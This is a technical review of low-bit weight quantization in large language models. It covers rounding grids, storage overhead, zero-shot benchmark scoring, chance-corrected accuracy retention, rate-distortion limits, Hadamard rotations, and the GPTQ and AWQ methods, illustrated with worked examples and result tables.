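# Low-bit weight quantization and zero-shot accuracy in large language models: what is preserved and where it breaks down

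## Quantization, the benchmarks and how a loss is measured

Quantization represents a neural network's numbers with fewer bits than the network used in training. In a large language model, most of these numbers are weights, the fixed parameters that training produces, and the rest are activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for each input. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per weight. Quantization cuts this to 8, 4, 3 or even 2 bits, which limits each weight to 256, 16, 8 or 4 values. The rounding saves memory and often time, but it changes the model's output. Researchers have mostly judged the damage by accuracy on a few multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. They compare the quantized model with its full-precision baseline, the same model with 16-bit weights and activations, scored under the same protocol.

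### Why store weights in few bits

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so a model needs about two gigabytes for every billion weights. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose 80 billion parameters take up 159.4 GB. The same weights would fit in about 40 GB at 4 bits and about 20 GB at 2 bits.

The other reason to quantize a model is speed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the weights it uses from memory. When a machine serves a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If a model has 8 billion weights and the memory delivers 1,000 GB per second, reading the weights for each token takes 16 milliseconds at 16 bits per weight (16 GB) and 4 milliseconds at 4 bits (4 GB).

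Real speed gains are smaller than the cut in bits, partly because the processor must also turn the stored codes back into ordinary numbers. *EfficientQAT* (2024) reports that 2-bit weights made a forward pass 2.9 to 4.4 times faster, well short of the eightfold cut in bits. *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 95.6 tokens per second for LLaMA2-7B at 16 bits and between 112.9 and 159.4 for three 4-bit versions. The newer LLaMA3-8B ran at 79.7 tokens per second at 16 bits, and two of its three 4-bit versions were slower. The paper gives the 16-bit and 4-bit speeds separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the saving in time, unlike the saving in memory, depends heavily on the software.

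Weight-only quantization stores the weights in fewer bits but leaves the arithmetic in 16 bits. It is written as W4A16 for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, or W2A16 for 2-bit weights. Weight-activation quantization, such as W4A4, also rounds the activations, so that suitable chips can multiply the small integers directly. This helps most where arithmetic is the bottleneck, for instance when a server processes long prompts or handles many users at once. It is also harder to do well, because activations depend on the input and vary between layers and tokens, whereas weights are fixed and can be examined in advance (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*).

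Methods also differ in whether they train the model. Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a finished model without retraining it at scale. Many PTQ methods run a small text sample, the calibration data, through the model to find which errors matter; Huang and colleagues used 128 samples of 2,048 tokens each from WikiText2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains the model, or trains it further, using rounded weights in the forward pass. The training software also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, so that updates too small to change the rounded weights can accumulate. QAT takes longer. Converting LLaMA2-7B to 4 bits took Huang and colleagues 12 minutes with AWQ and 17 with GPTQ, two widely used PTQ methods. *EfficientQAT*, which describes a form of QAT designed to use less compute, reports 4.8 hours for a model of that size.

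### Rounding to a grid

Most of these methods start from the same formula. It needs a scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring allowed values, and an offset z, which fixes where the grid begins. For b bits and a set of weights that runs from w_min to w_max:

s = (w_max − w_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)  and  z = −w_min / s

q = clamp(round(w / s + z), 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

ŵ = s × (q − z)

The file stores q, a whole number between 0 and 2ᵇ − 1. The clamp sets any value outside that range to the nearest endpoint. When the model runs, it computes with ŵ, an approximation of the original weight w. The simplest method, round-to-nearest (RTN), applies the formula to every weight with no further adjustment.

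If eight weights range from −0.9 to 0.9, a 4-bit grid over that range has 16 values and a step of 1.8 / 15 = 0.12. A 2-bit grid has four values (−0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9) and a step of 0.6.

| Weight | 4-bit value | Squared error | 2-bit value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.0025 | −0.30 | 0.0025 |
| −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.0004 | −0.30 | 0.0100 |
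| −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.0001 | −0.30 | 0.0625 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0016 | 0.30 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.0004 | 0.30 | 0.0100 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.0075 | | 0.1275 |

Going from 4 bits to 2 multiplies the summed squared error by 17. At 2 bits, six different weights are rounded to only two values, and −0.05, which contributed almost nothing to the layer's output, becomes −0.3. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes that the error of a single weight inside the range can reach half a step. In this example, half a step is 0.06 at 4 bits and 0.3 at 2 bits.

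The example leaves the offset z unrounded (7.5 at 4 bits and 1.5 at 2 bits). Huang and colleagues, like most of the field, round z to a whole number, which puts zero on the grid and reduces the memory needed to store the offset. At 2 bits, where the grid has only four values, rounding z would shift the grid by half a step and raise the error for these eight weights to about 0.40.

The two outermost weights set the step for all eight. If the six inner weights had their own scale, their 2-bit step would be 0.25 and their summed error 0.025 instead of 0.1275. Quantization software therefore divides the weights into groups, often of 128 neighbours, and gives each group its own scale, so that an outlier, a value far larger than those around it, affects only the weights in its group. Grouping can improve accuracy substantially. When Huang and colleagues quantized LLaMA3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ,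 its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 44.9% without groups and 61.7% with groups of 128.

Scales and offsets also take up storage. *Fast and Efficient 2-bit LLM Inference on GPU* (2023) gives the total as b + (b + 16) / g bits per weight for b-bit weights in groups of g, where each group has a 16-bit scale and a b-bit offset. For 2-bit weights in groups of 128, that is 2 + 18/128, or about 2.14 bits. With an 8-bit offset, the case worked through in *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025), the scale and offset add 24/128 = 0.1875 bits, for a total of 2.19. Smaller groups follow the weights more closely but take more storage. With 2-bit offsets, groups of 32 need 2.56 bits per weight and groups of 16 need 3.13, which is more than a 3-bit model without groups.

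One remedy is to quantize the scales as well. If groups of 16 had 4-bit scales, and every 16 groups shared one 16-bit scale and one 4-bit offset for those scales, the total would fall from 3.13 to about 2.45 bits. Some methods also store a codebook, a fixed list of values or short vectors, and keep only an index for each weight or block of weights. For these methods, *CoS-VQ* (2026) calculates the total by adding the bits for indices, scales, codebooks and auxiliary data, then dividing by the number of weights. Two results labeled "2-bit" can come from models of noticeably different size.

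### Five multiple-choice benchmarks

Five tests recur throughout the literature on low-bit models, usually with one average over all of them.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests practical knowledge of everyday objects. For each item, crowdworkers wrote a goal, a way to reach it and a similar method that fails. In one item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the two solutions are to blow air into a tin can or into a trash bag and close it with a rubber band. The two solutions differ by only one or two words in roughly 60% of items. People scored 94.9% on the benchmark.

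ARC is a collection of 7,787 science questions from school tests for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, split it in two using two simple programs. One searched a large body of web text for the answer, and the other measured how often words occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge (1,172 test items), and the rest became ARC-Easy (2,376). One question in ARC-Easy asks which property of air a barometer measures. An example from ARC-Challenge asks which property of a mineral a person can judge by sight alone. The answer is lustre, but "mineral" appears more often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

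HellaSwag gives the start of a scene or a how-to text and four possible continuations. In one item, a woman chases a dog outside to bathe it, and in the right continuation she gets the dog wet before it escapes again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues kept those that fooled a classifier but not human readers (*HellaSwag*, 2019). People answered 95.6% of the items correctly.

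WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out who or what a blank in a sentence refers to. For example, the model must choose one of the two names to complete "Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ has less time before school." Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, removed items that simple classifiers could solve from statistical patterns, and people scored 94% on the remaining items. The test set's answers are not public, so researchers generally report accuracy on the 1,267 validation items, where the correct answers are balanced between the first and second options, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

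"Zero-shot" here means, as in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, that the prompt contains no solved examples and the weights are not adjusted for the task. Evaluation is still zero-shot after calibration if the calibration text is ordinary prose without benchmark questions. Zero-shot evaluation suits quantization research because it needs no further training, which could repair or hide the damage from quantization.

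### From likelihoods to accuracy

In the usual set-up the model never writes an answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the procedure in lm-eval, the popular evaluation software that they maintain. For an ARC question the prompt is the word "Question", the question itself and the word "Answer". The software appends each option in turn, reads off the probability that the model assigns to every token of the option given everything before it, and adds up the logarithms:

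log P(option | question) = Σ log P(token i | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. Accuracy depends only on which option ranks highest, so quantization can shift every probability without changing accuracy.

Each additional token lowers the summed log-likelihood, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The common correction divides the sum by the option's length in characters or bytes. Suppose a 10-character option has a log-likelihood of −2.5 and a 25-character option has −4.0. The short option has the higher sum, but the long one scores higher per character, at −0.16 against −0.25. lm-eval reports accuracy from the raw sums as acc and from the length-normalised scores as acc_norm. *Multiple choice normalization*, a note from EleutherAI, the research group behind lm-eval, lists another variant, which subtracts the option's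 log-likelihood without the question. GPT-3's developers used this variant for ARC.

None of these rules is neutral. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. WinoGrande largely avoids length bias because the standard method, as *WinoDict* (2022) explains, puts each name into the blank and compares the likelihood of the words that follow ("has less time before school"), which are the same for both options.

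In quantization studies, the practical danger is comparing scores computed under different rules. Huang and colleagues report a HellaSwag score of 60.2% for LLaMA3-8B at 16 bits, but the same table lists 78.1% for SpinQuant with weights rounded to 4 bits and activations to 8 bits. Rounding is very unlikely to have added 18 points. More plausibly, the SpinQuant row uses length-normalised scores and the others use raw ones.

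The form of the question matters at least as much. Some evaluators list lettered options in the prompt and score only the letters, which requires the model to connect its choice to a label (*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, 2026). Biderman and colleagues tested ARC-Challenge with and without lettered options in the prompt. Adding them raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. These differences are far larger than most effects of 4-bit quantization, so a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to quantization unless the baseline used the same prompt and scoring rule.

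### Chance levels and what remains above them

Random guessing scores about 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande, which have two options, and about 25% on HellaSwag and both parts of ARC, which have four. A few ARC questions have three or five options, and Clark and colleagues put the exact guessing score at 25.02%. Random guessing therefore averages (50 + 25 + 25 + 25 + 50) / 5 = 35% across the five tasks.

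This high floor makes raw percentages misleading. Imagine a model that averages 70% at 16 bits and 36% after quantization. Dividing one by the other suggests that about half of its ability survived. But 35 of those 36 points are available to a model that knows nothing. Chance-corrected retention removes the floor from both numbers:

retention = (quantized accuracy − chance) / (full-precision accuracy − chance)

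Here the formula gives (36 − 35) / (70 − 35), or about 3%. Real cases are similar. The table applies the formula to the scores Huang and colleagues measured for LLaMA3-8B, released in April 2024, when quantized with GPTQ at W2A16 in groups of 128.

| Benchmark | Chance | 16-bit | 2-bit GPTQ | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 79.9 | 53.9 | 13% |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 80.1 | 28.8 | 7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 50.4 | 19.9 | −20% |
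| HellaSwag | 25 | 60.2 | 27.7 | 8% |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 72.8 | 50.5 | 2% |
| Average | 35 | 68.6 | 36.2 | 4% |

The same method kept 96% of the unquantized model's above-chance accuracy at 4 bits (an average accuracy of 67.3%) and 79% at 3 bits (61.7%). Without subtracting chance accuracy, the figures would be 98% and 90%, so the raw ratio understates the loss even when a model is still well above chance.

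The negative value for ARC-Challenge means that the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, as did nearly all the collapsed versions of LLaMA3-8B in that study, which scored between 17% and 23%. This is probably because the benchmark selects questions on which word association points to a wrong answer, and a badly damaged model may have little else left. Retention also becomes unstable when the baseline is itself close to chance. For a small model that scores 27% on ARC-Challenge, a one-point change in accuracy, which sampling noise alone can produce, moves retention by 50 percentage points.

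Perplexity is the usual companion to accuracy. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among six equally likely tokens. Biderman and colleagues warn that perplexities from models with different tokenizers are not comparable, but quantization does not change the tokenizer, so a quantized model can be compared with its unquantized baseline.

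Perplexity uses the probability of every token, so it reflects small changes that leave the ranking of answers intact, and it still distinguishes models whose accuracy has fallen to near chance. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, 2-bit LLaMA3-8B averaged 36.2% with GPTQ and 34.9% with AWQ, both close to guessing, but the WikiText2 perplexities were about 210 and 1.7 million, against 6.1 for the baseline. At 4 bits with groups of 128, GPTQ had a slightly better WikiText2 perplexity than AWQ (6.5 against 6.6) but a slightly worse average accuracy (67.3% against 68.2%). Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. The 2-bit GPTQ model was calibrated on data from WikiText2, and its perplexity rose from about 210 on that corpus to about 41,000 on C4, a collection of web pages.

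## Theory: the least error that low-bit weights must cause

Low bit widths cause some loss that no method can avoid, and imperfect methods add more. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, separates the two. It gives the smallest average squared error that any method can achieve when storing numbers from a known distribution in a given number of bits.

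### The limit for Gaussian weights

For independent values from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ², stored at R bits each, the limit is

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

This bound follows from a volume argument. A block of n weights is a point in n-dimensional space, and for large n nearly all such points lie within a distance of about √(nσ²) from the origin. With R bits per weight, the quantizer has 2^(nR) points to choose from. Keeping the squared error per weight below D requires balls of radius √(nD) around those points to cover the ball of radius √(nσ²). The large ball has (σ²/D)^(n/2) times the volume of a small one, so 2^(nR) must be at least (σ²/D)^(n/2), which rearranges to D ≥ σ² × 2^(−2R).

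| Bits per weight | Least squared error, as a share of σ² | Typical error relative to a typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0039 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1/2 |

Each bit removed multiplies the least possible squared error by four. The first cuts therefore add little error, and at 8 bits the minimum is only 0.000015. Going from 4 bits to 3 adds 0.012 to the minimum, and going from 3 bits to 2 adds 0.047.

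The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for language models. Training starts from independent Gaussian weights, and *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) reports that the trained weights still resemble them statistically, although some models, mostly older ones, have outliers. A Gaussian is the hardest distribution to compress for a given variance, so weights with some other structure could in principle do better than the table.

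Real quantizers approach the limit only when they quantize many weights together. The table below gives errors at 2 bits for Gaussian weights with variance 1. The middle three errors are from *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the number of bits an ideal code would need to match each error.

| 2-bit quantizer | Squared error | Bits an ideal code would need |
|---|---|---|
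| Even grid from smallest to largest weight, groups of 128 | about 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Best one-at-a-time quantizer | 0.118 | 1.54 |
| 8-dimensional codebook | 0.089 | 1.74 |
| Trellis code over 256 weights | 0.069 | 1.93 |
| Limit | 0.063 | 2.0 |

The first row is a calculation for plain round-to-nearest. The weights in a group of 128 typically span about ±2.6 standard deviations, so the two outer grid values serve only about 8% of the weights and the other 92% share the two inner ones. The best quantizer that rounds each weight separately moves its four values inward, to about ±0.45 and ±1.51 standard deviations, which increases the error on extreme weights but lowers the average. Codebooks and trellis codes reduce the error further by choosing values for whole blocks of weights. Trellis coding brings it to within about 10% of the theoretical minimum, so better codes alone cannot improve 2-bit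 storage of Gaussian weights much further.

### The error that reaches a layer's output

Equal errors in two weights can have very different effects. A linear layer multiplies its weight matrix W by a vector of activations x, so a quantized matrix Ŵ changes the output by (Ŵ − W)x. The squared length of a vector v equals tr(vvᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging over inputs, written E, therefore gives

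E‖(Ŵ − W)x‖² = tr((Ŵ − W) H (Ŵ − W)ᵀ),  with H = E[xxᵀ]

Tseng and colleagues note that most leading PTQ methods try to minimise this quantity. The matrix H, estimated from calibration data, summarises the layer's inputs. Its diagonal holds the average square of each input, so an error in a weight increases the quantity more when that weight multiplies large inputs. The other entries hold the average product of each pair of inputs, which is large when the two tend to rise and fall together.

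Suppose an output depends on two inputs, each with an average square of 1, and the average product of the two is 0.9. If rounding raises both weights by 0.1, the squared output error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.038. If rounding raises one weight by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the errors nearly cancel, and the squared output error is 0.002. The squared error in the weights is 0.02 in both cases. A method that uses H can therefore round a weight to the more distant grid value when this offsets an error elsewhere, while round-to-nearest cannot. GPTQ builds on this idea.

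Knowing H also lowers the least possible error. For a method that ignores H, the error is σ² × 2^(−2R) times the arithmetic mean of H's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the inputs vary along H's principal directions. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy show that the best possible method replaces the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, provided there are enough bits for every direction to receive some. In the two-input example, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the mean falls from 1 to 0.44, and the same error can be reached with about 0.6 fewer bits per weight. With either mean, removing one bit per weight multiplies the error by four.

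How much of this saving GPTQ achieves depends on H. Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *WaterSIC* that GPTQ's gap to the limit can be arbitrarily large. Their method, also called WaterSIC, gives some columns of the matrix a finer grid than others and then losslessly compresses the resulting integers. At high bit rates, it stays within 0.255 bits of the limit for every H. GPTQ's worst case may be uncommon in practice. Using activation statistics from Llama-3-8B and a random rotation, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy estimate that GPTQ is within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC.

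That comparison also assumes a high bit rate, and at 2 bits the difference is large. On Llama-3.2-1B, which has a WikiText2 perplexity of 9.76 before quantization, Lifar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 16.2 for WaterSIC at 2 bits and 86.8 for GPTQ with similar compression at 1.94 bits. Part of the gain may come from additional corrections in WaterSIC, including one for errors carried over from earlier layers.

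### Outliers and rotations

On an ordinary grid, all the weights in a group share one scale, a practical restriction that the rate-distortion limit does not include. For example, a group of 16 weights might have 15 between −1 and 1 and one equal to 8. A 4-bit grid from −1 to 8 has a step of 9/15 = 0.6, so the 15 ordinary weights can only be rounded to −1, −0.4, 0.2 or 0.8, as if they had 2 bits each. Without the outlier, the step would be 2/15 = 0.13 and their squared error about 20 times smaller. Clipping the outlier to 1 would also allow the finer grid, but it would change that weight by 7.

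A rotation spreads the outlier over the whole group instead. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity and

Wx = (WQᵀ)(Qx)

Software can therefore quantize WQᵀ in place of W and give the layer Qx in place of x. Before rounding, this leaves the output unchanged. A common choice for Q is a random Hadamard rotation, which randomly flips the signs of the n coordinates and then replaces them with n sums. Every coordinate enters every sum with a plus or minus sign, and each sum is divided by √n.

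With 16 weights, the outlier contributes 8/4 = 2 or −2 to each sum, and the other 15 weights typically add or subtract about 0.6 in total. The rotated weights lie mostly between −3 and 3, which reduces the step from 0.6 to about 0.4 and the squared error by more than half. Larger groups gain more, because the same outlier among 128 weights shifts each sum by only 0.7. The step then falls to just under 0.3, and the squared error to about a fifth of its unrotated value. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) reports a similar case with 15 Gaussian values and one outlier on a 4-bit grid, where a Hadamard rotation raised the ratio of signal to rounding noise from 17.2 to 21.6 decibels, reducing the squared error by a factor of 2.75.

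A random Hadamard rotation works for any pattern of outliers because a sum of many terms with random signs behaves much like a Gaussian draw, which is rarely much larger than its typical size. In a group of 128 weights, a single outlier can be √128 = 11.3 times the root-mean-square weight. After the rotation, the largest weight is on average at most √(2 ln 256) = 3.3 times the root-mean-square. The random signs are necessary because a fixed Hadamard matrix turns some vectors with entries of equal magnitude into spikes.

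Rotation brings a shared-scale grid closer to the rate-distortion limit for Gaussian weights, but does not lower that limit. It also gives codebooks the Gaussian inputs they were designed for. Jokar finds that flattening helps less on 4-bit floating-point formats, whose values are already concentrated near zero.

### What low-bit networks can express

The limits so far apply to low-bit approximations of given weights, and hence to PTQ. Quantization-aware training can search for different weights that compute the same function, so a more basic question is whether any network with low-bit weights can compute it. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies this question for a simplified transformer with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no layer normalization.

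Zhang proves that networks with 2 or more bits per weight can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. The networks can be fairly narrow, but their depth may have to grow exponentially. Quantization starts from a model of fixed size, so the theorem does not guarantee that the quantized model will be accurate.

By contrast, Zhang proves that with 1-bit weights, whose values are 0 and 1, some functions lie at least a fixed distance from anything the network can compute, whatever its width and depth. The counterexample is a bump function that equals 1 at 0 and 0 at −1 and 1, and the proof relies on the network outputting 0 when its input is 0. Zhang concludes that three-valued weights, at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, are the limiting precision.

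This conclusion depends on what the network may store besides its weights. Park, Park and Hwang (2024) prove in *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* that networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 can represent every function between fixed-point numbers, if the biases (constants added inside each unit) have high precision. A bias allows a nonzero output at zero input, which removes the obstacle in Zhang's proof. Practical formats also keep some high-precision numbers, such as scales. In *ParetoQ* (2025), a study of training at 1 to 4 bits, a 1-bit LLaMA-3 8B had a WikiText2 perplexity of 9.5, which is clearly worse than the 6.15 at full precision but not a collapse.

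Zhang's remaining main result is that the output moves by at most ε if no weight moves by more than δ, where δ is proportional to ε / n^(L+3) for n bits and L layers. Zhang interprets this as gradual, polynomial degradation as bits decrease. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very strict. For 4 bits and 32 layers, the factor 1/n^(L+3) is about 10⁻²¹. The condition also becomes stricter as n grows. The formula therefore cannot predict the loss of a real model.

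The paper's experiments include eight models from 2024, trained at low precision with LLM-QAT, an early QAT method for language models. The accuracies below are averages over eight tasks: the five described earlier plus BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Social IQA and OpenBookQA. Guessing would average about 35.4%. Zhang gives no full-precision scores, so the baselines shown here come from *ParetoQ*, which lists the same 2-bit and 3-bit results for LLM-QAT as Zhang does.

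| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-125M | 48.5 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 40.1 |
| MobileLLM-350M | 54.8 | 54.4 | 49.5 | 42.5 |
| MobileLLM-600M | 58.2 | 57.9 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| MobileLLM-1B | 62.1 | 61.2 | 55.5 | 41.6 |
| MobileLLM-1.5B | 62.7 | 61.7 | 57.1 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-1B | 58.5 | 54.8 | 49.2 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA-3B | 65.2 | 63.8 | 55.8 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA-8B | 70.2 | 68.3 | 61.6 | 51.7 |

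Four-bit weights lower average zero-shot accuracy by 0.3 to 3.7 points, 3-bit weights by 5.0 to 9.4, and 2-bit weights by 8.4 to 20.5. LLaMA-8B keeps 95% of its above-chance accuracy at 4 bits, 75% at 3 bits and 47% at 2 bits. The 2-bit averages overstate the ability of some of the small models, because a model that always answers "yes" scores 62.2% on BoolQ. MobileLLM-125M's score on that task rose from 56.3% at 16 bits to 61.8% at 2 bits.

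These losses are consistent with gradual degradation, but 2-bit weights can lose less accuracy than this. *ParetoQ* used its own training recipe and reached 67.0% with the same LLaMA-8B at 2 bits, or 91% retention. Most of the 18.5-point drop in the table therefore comes from the training method.

### From layer error to wrong answers

Knowing each layer's error exactly would still not determine accuracy, because each layer passes its error to later layers, which may amplify or dampen it. *QAM-W* (2026), which describes a codebook method for pairs of weights, derives a chain of bounds from weight error to layer error to the difference between the original and quantized models' output probabilities. It does not try to bound perplexity directly, on the grounds that a bound based on weight error would be too loose to be useful. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the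 Linearity Theorem* (2024) connects layer-wise squared error to the rise in perplexity, but not to accuracy.

Measured loss roughly follows the fourfold rule. In Lifar and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B, WaterSIC's perplexity was 9.92 at 4 bits, 10.57 at 3, 16.19 at 2 and 82.44 at 1. The added loss per token, which is the log of each perplexity minus the log of the baseline's, was 0.016, 0.080, 0.51 and 2.1. Each bit removed multiplied it by between four and a little over six.

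Accuracy behaves differently because it depends only on how the model ranks the options. Suppose the right option has a log-likelihood of −10 and the wrong one −11, a margin of 1. If quantization lowers both scores by 3, the model predicts the text much worse but still answers correctly. If quantization lowers the right score by 0.6 and raises the wrong one by 0.6, the answer changes, even though each score moved far less. Quantization makes a correct answer wrong only if it shifts the difference between the scores toward the wrong option by more than the margin.

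Now suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions correctly, each with a margin of 2, and quantization to 4 bits adds a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 to each margin. If the squared error quadruples with each bit removed, the standard deviation doubles.

| Bits | Standard deviation of the error | Squared error | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,000 |
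| 3 | 1 | 1 | 977 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 841 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 691 |

The error grows by the same factor with each bit removed, but going from 4 bits to 3 loses 23 correct answers, while going from 3 to 2 loses 136. Real margins vary from question to question. A benchmark with many narrow margins loses accuracy sooner, and some wrong answers become right by luck, which hides part of the damage. The same layer error can therefore reduce accuracy much more for one model or benchmark than for another.

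Actual collapses can be steeper than the fourfold rule predicts. With the error in the two-option example set to match GPTQ's 96% retention on LLaMA3-8B at 4 bits, the rule predicts retention of about 70% at 3 bits and 39% at 2 bits. Retention calculated from Huang and colleagues' measured scores is 79% and 4%. Between 3 and 2 bits, the error that reached the model's answers must have grown far more than fourfold, or the margins must have shrunk.

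## Method papers: rounding weights to an even grid

GPTQ and AWQ, the two best-known PTQ methods, store weights on an even grid, just as round-to-nearest does. They improve on round-to-nearest by adjusting the weights before rounding them. GPTQ shifts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the errors from earlier rounding, and AWQ rescales the weights that multiply the largest activations. At 2 bits these adjustments are often not enough to preserve accuracy, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 add further corrections.

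### GPTQ

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, treat each linear layer as a separate problem. The grid is fixed in advance, and the aim is to minimise the layer-output error from the previous section. The rows of the weight matrix do not affect one another in this problem, but weights in the same row do, through H, the matrix of average input products. For one layer, the procedure is as follows:

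1. Run the calibration text through the model, compute H from the layer's inputs and invert it.
2. Round the first column of weights to the nearest grid values.
3. In each row, shift all the weights that are still unrounded to compensate for the error just made.
4. Remove the finished column from H⁻¹ and repeat with the next one.

If w is the weight in column q and ŵ its rounded value, the shift in step 3 is

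δ = −(w − ŵ) / [H⁻¹]qq × (row q of H⁻¹)

This is the shift that minimises the squared output error, given that the weight in column q must take the value ŵ.

For example, a row might have two weights, 0.28 and 0.46, to be rounded to multiples of 0.2. As in the earlier example, both inputs have an average square of 1 and their average product is 0.9, so the diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 5.26 and the off-diagonal entries are −4.74. Rounding the first weight to 0.2 leaves an error of 0.08, so the second weight moves by −0.08 / 5.26 × (−4.74) = +0.072, to 0.532. Its nearest grid value is now 0.6 instead of 0.4.

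| Stage | First weight | Second weight | Squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Round-to-nearest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0186 |
| GPTQ, first weight rounded | 0.2 | 0.532 | 0.0012 |
| GPTQ, both rounded | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0058 |

GPTQ moves the second weight further from its original value than round-to-nearest does, but cuts the output error to less than a third. The error rises again in the final step because no later weight can be adjusted to compensate for rounding the last one in a row.

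The update rule comes from an earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, which picked the best weight to round next in each row separately. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked about as well on large layers. With one order for all rows, the software updates H⁻¹ once per column instead of once per weight, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 4,000 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. They also processed columns in batches of 128. They computed the inverse in a more stable way because accumulated numerical errors could ruin layers in models with more than a few billion parameters. Quantizing a 175-billion-parameter model then took about four hours on one GPU.

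Their tests used OPT and BLOOM, two families of open models from 2022, with one grid per row and no smaller groups. The calibration data consisted of 128 passages of web text. These are the PIQA scores, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model | 16-bit | RTN, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | RTN, 3-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 72.4 | 67.6 | 70.7 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 50.5 | 73.3 |
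| OPT-66B | 79.8 | 60.1 | 79.3 | 50.9 | 71.3 |
| OPT-175B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 51.3 | 80.0 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 73.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| BLOOM-176B | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 53.3 | 77.7 |

Round-to-nearest was often good enough at 4 bits. At 3 bits, it reduced every OPT model in the table to near guessing, while GPTQ kept 97% of OPT-175B's above-chance accuracy and 82% of OPT-1.3B's. Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy, but OPT-66B was an exception, and Frantar and colleagues suspected that the many dead units in its early layers were the cause.

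Accuracy losses were larger on ARC-Challenge. OPT-175B fell from 43.9% to 42.8% at 4 bits and 41.0% at 3 bits. The 3-bit model therefore retained 85% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 97% on PIQA. BLOOM-176B fell from 45.0% to 44.2% at 4 bits and 40.7% at 3 bits.

The paper reports only perplexity for 2-bit weights, and only for the two largest models. With groups of 128 weights, OPT-175B's perplexity on WikiText2 rose from 8.34 to 9.58, a small enough increase to make 2-bit weights look promising.

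### AWQ

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128 raised its WikiText2 perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is the set of weights that multiply the same input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. A random choice gave 24.23, so weight size was a poor guide to importance.

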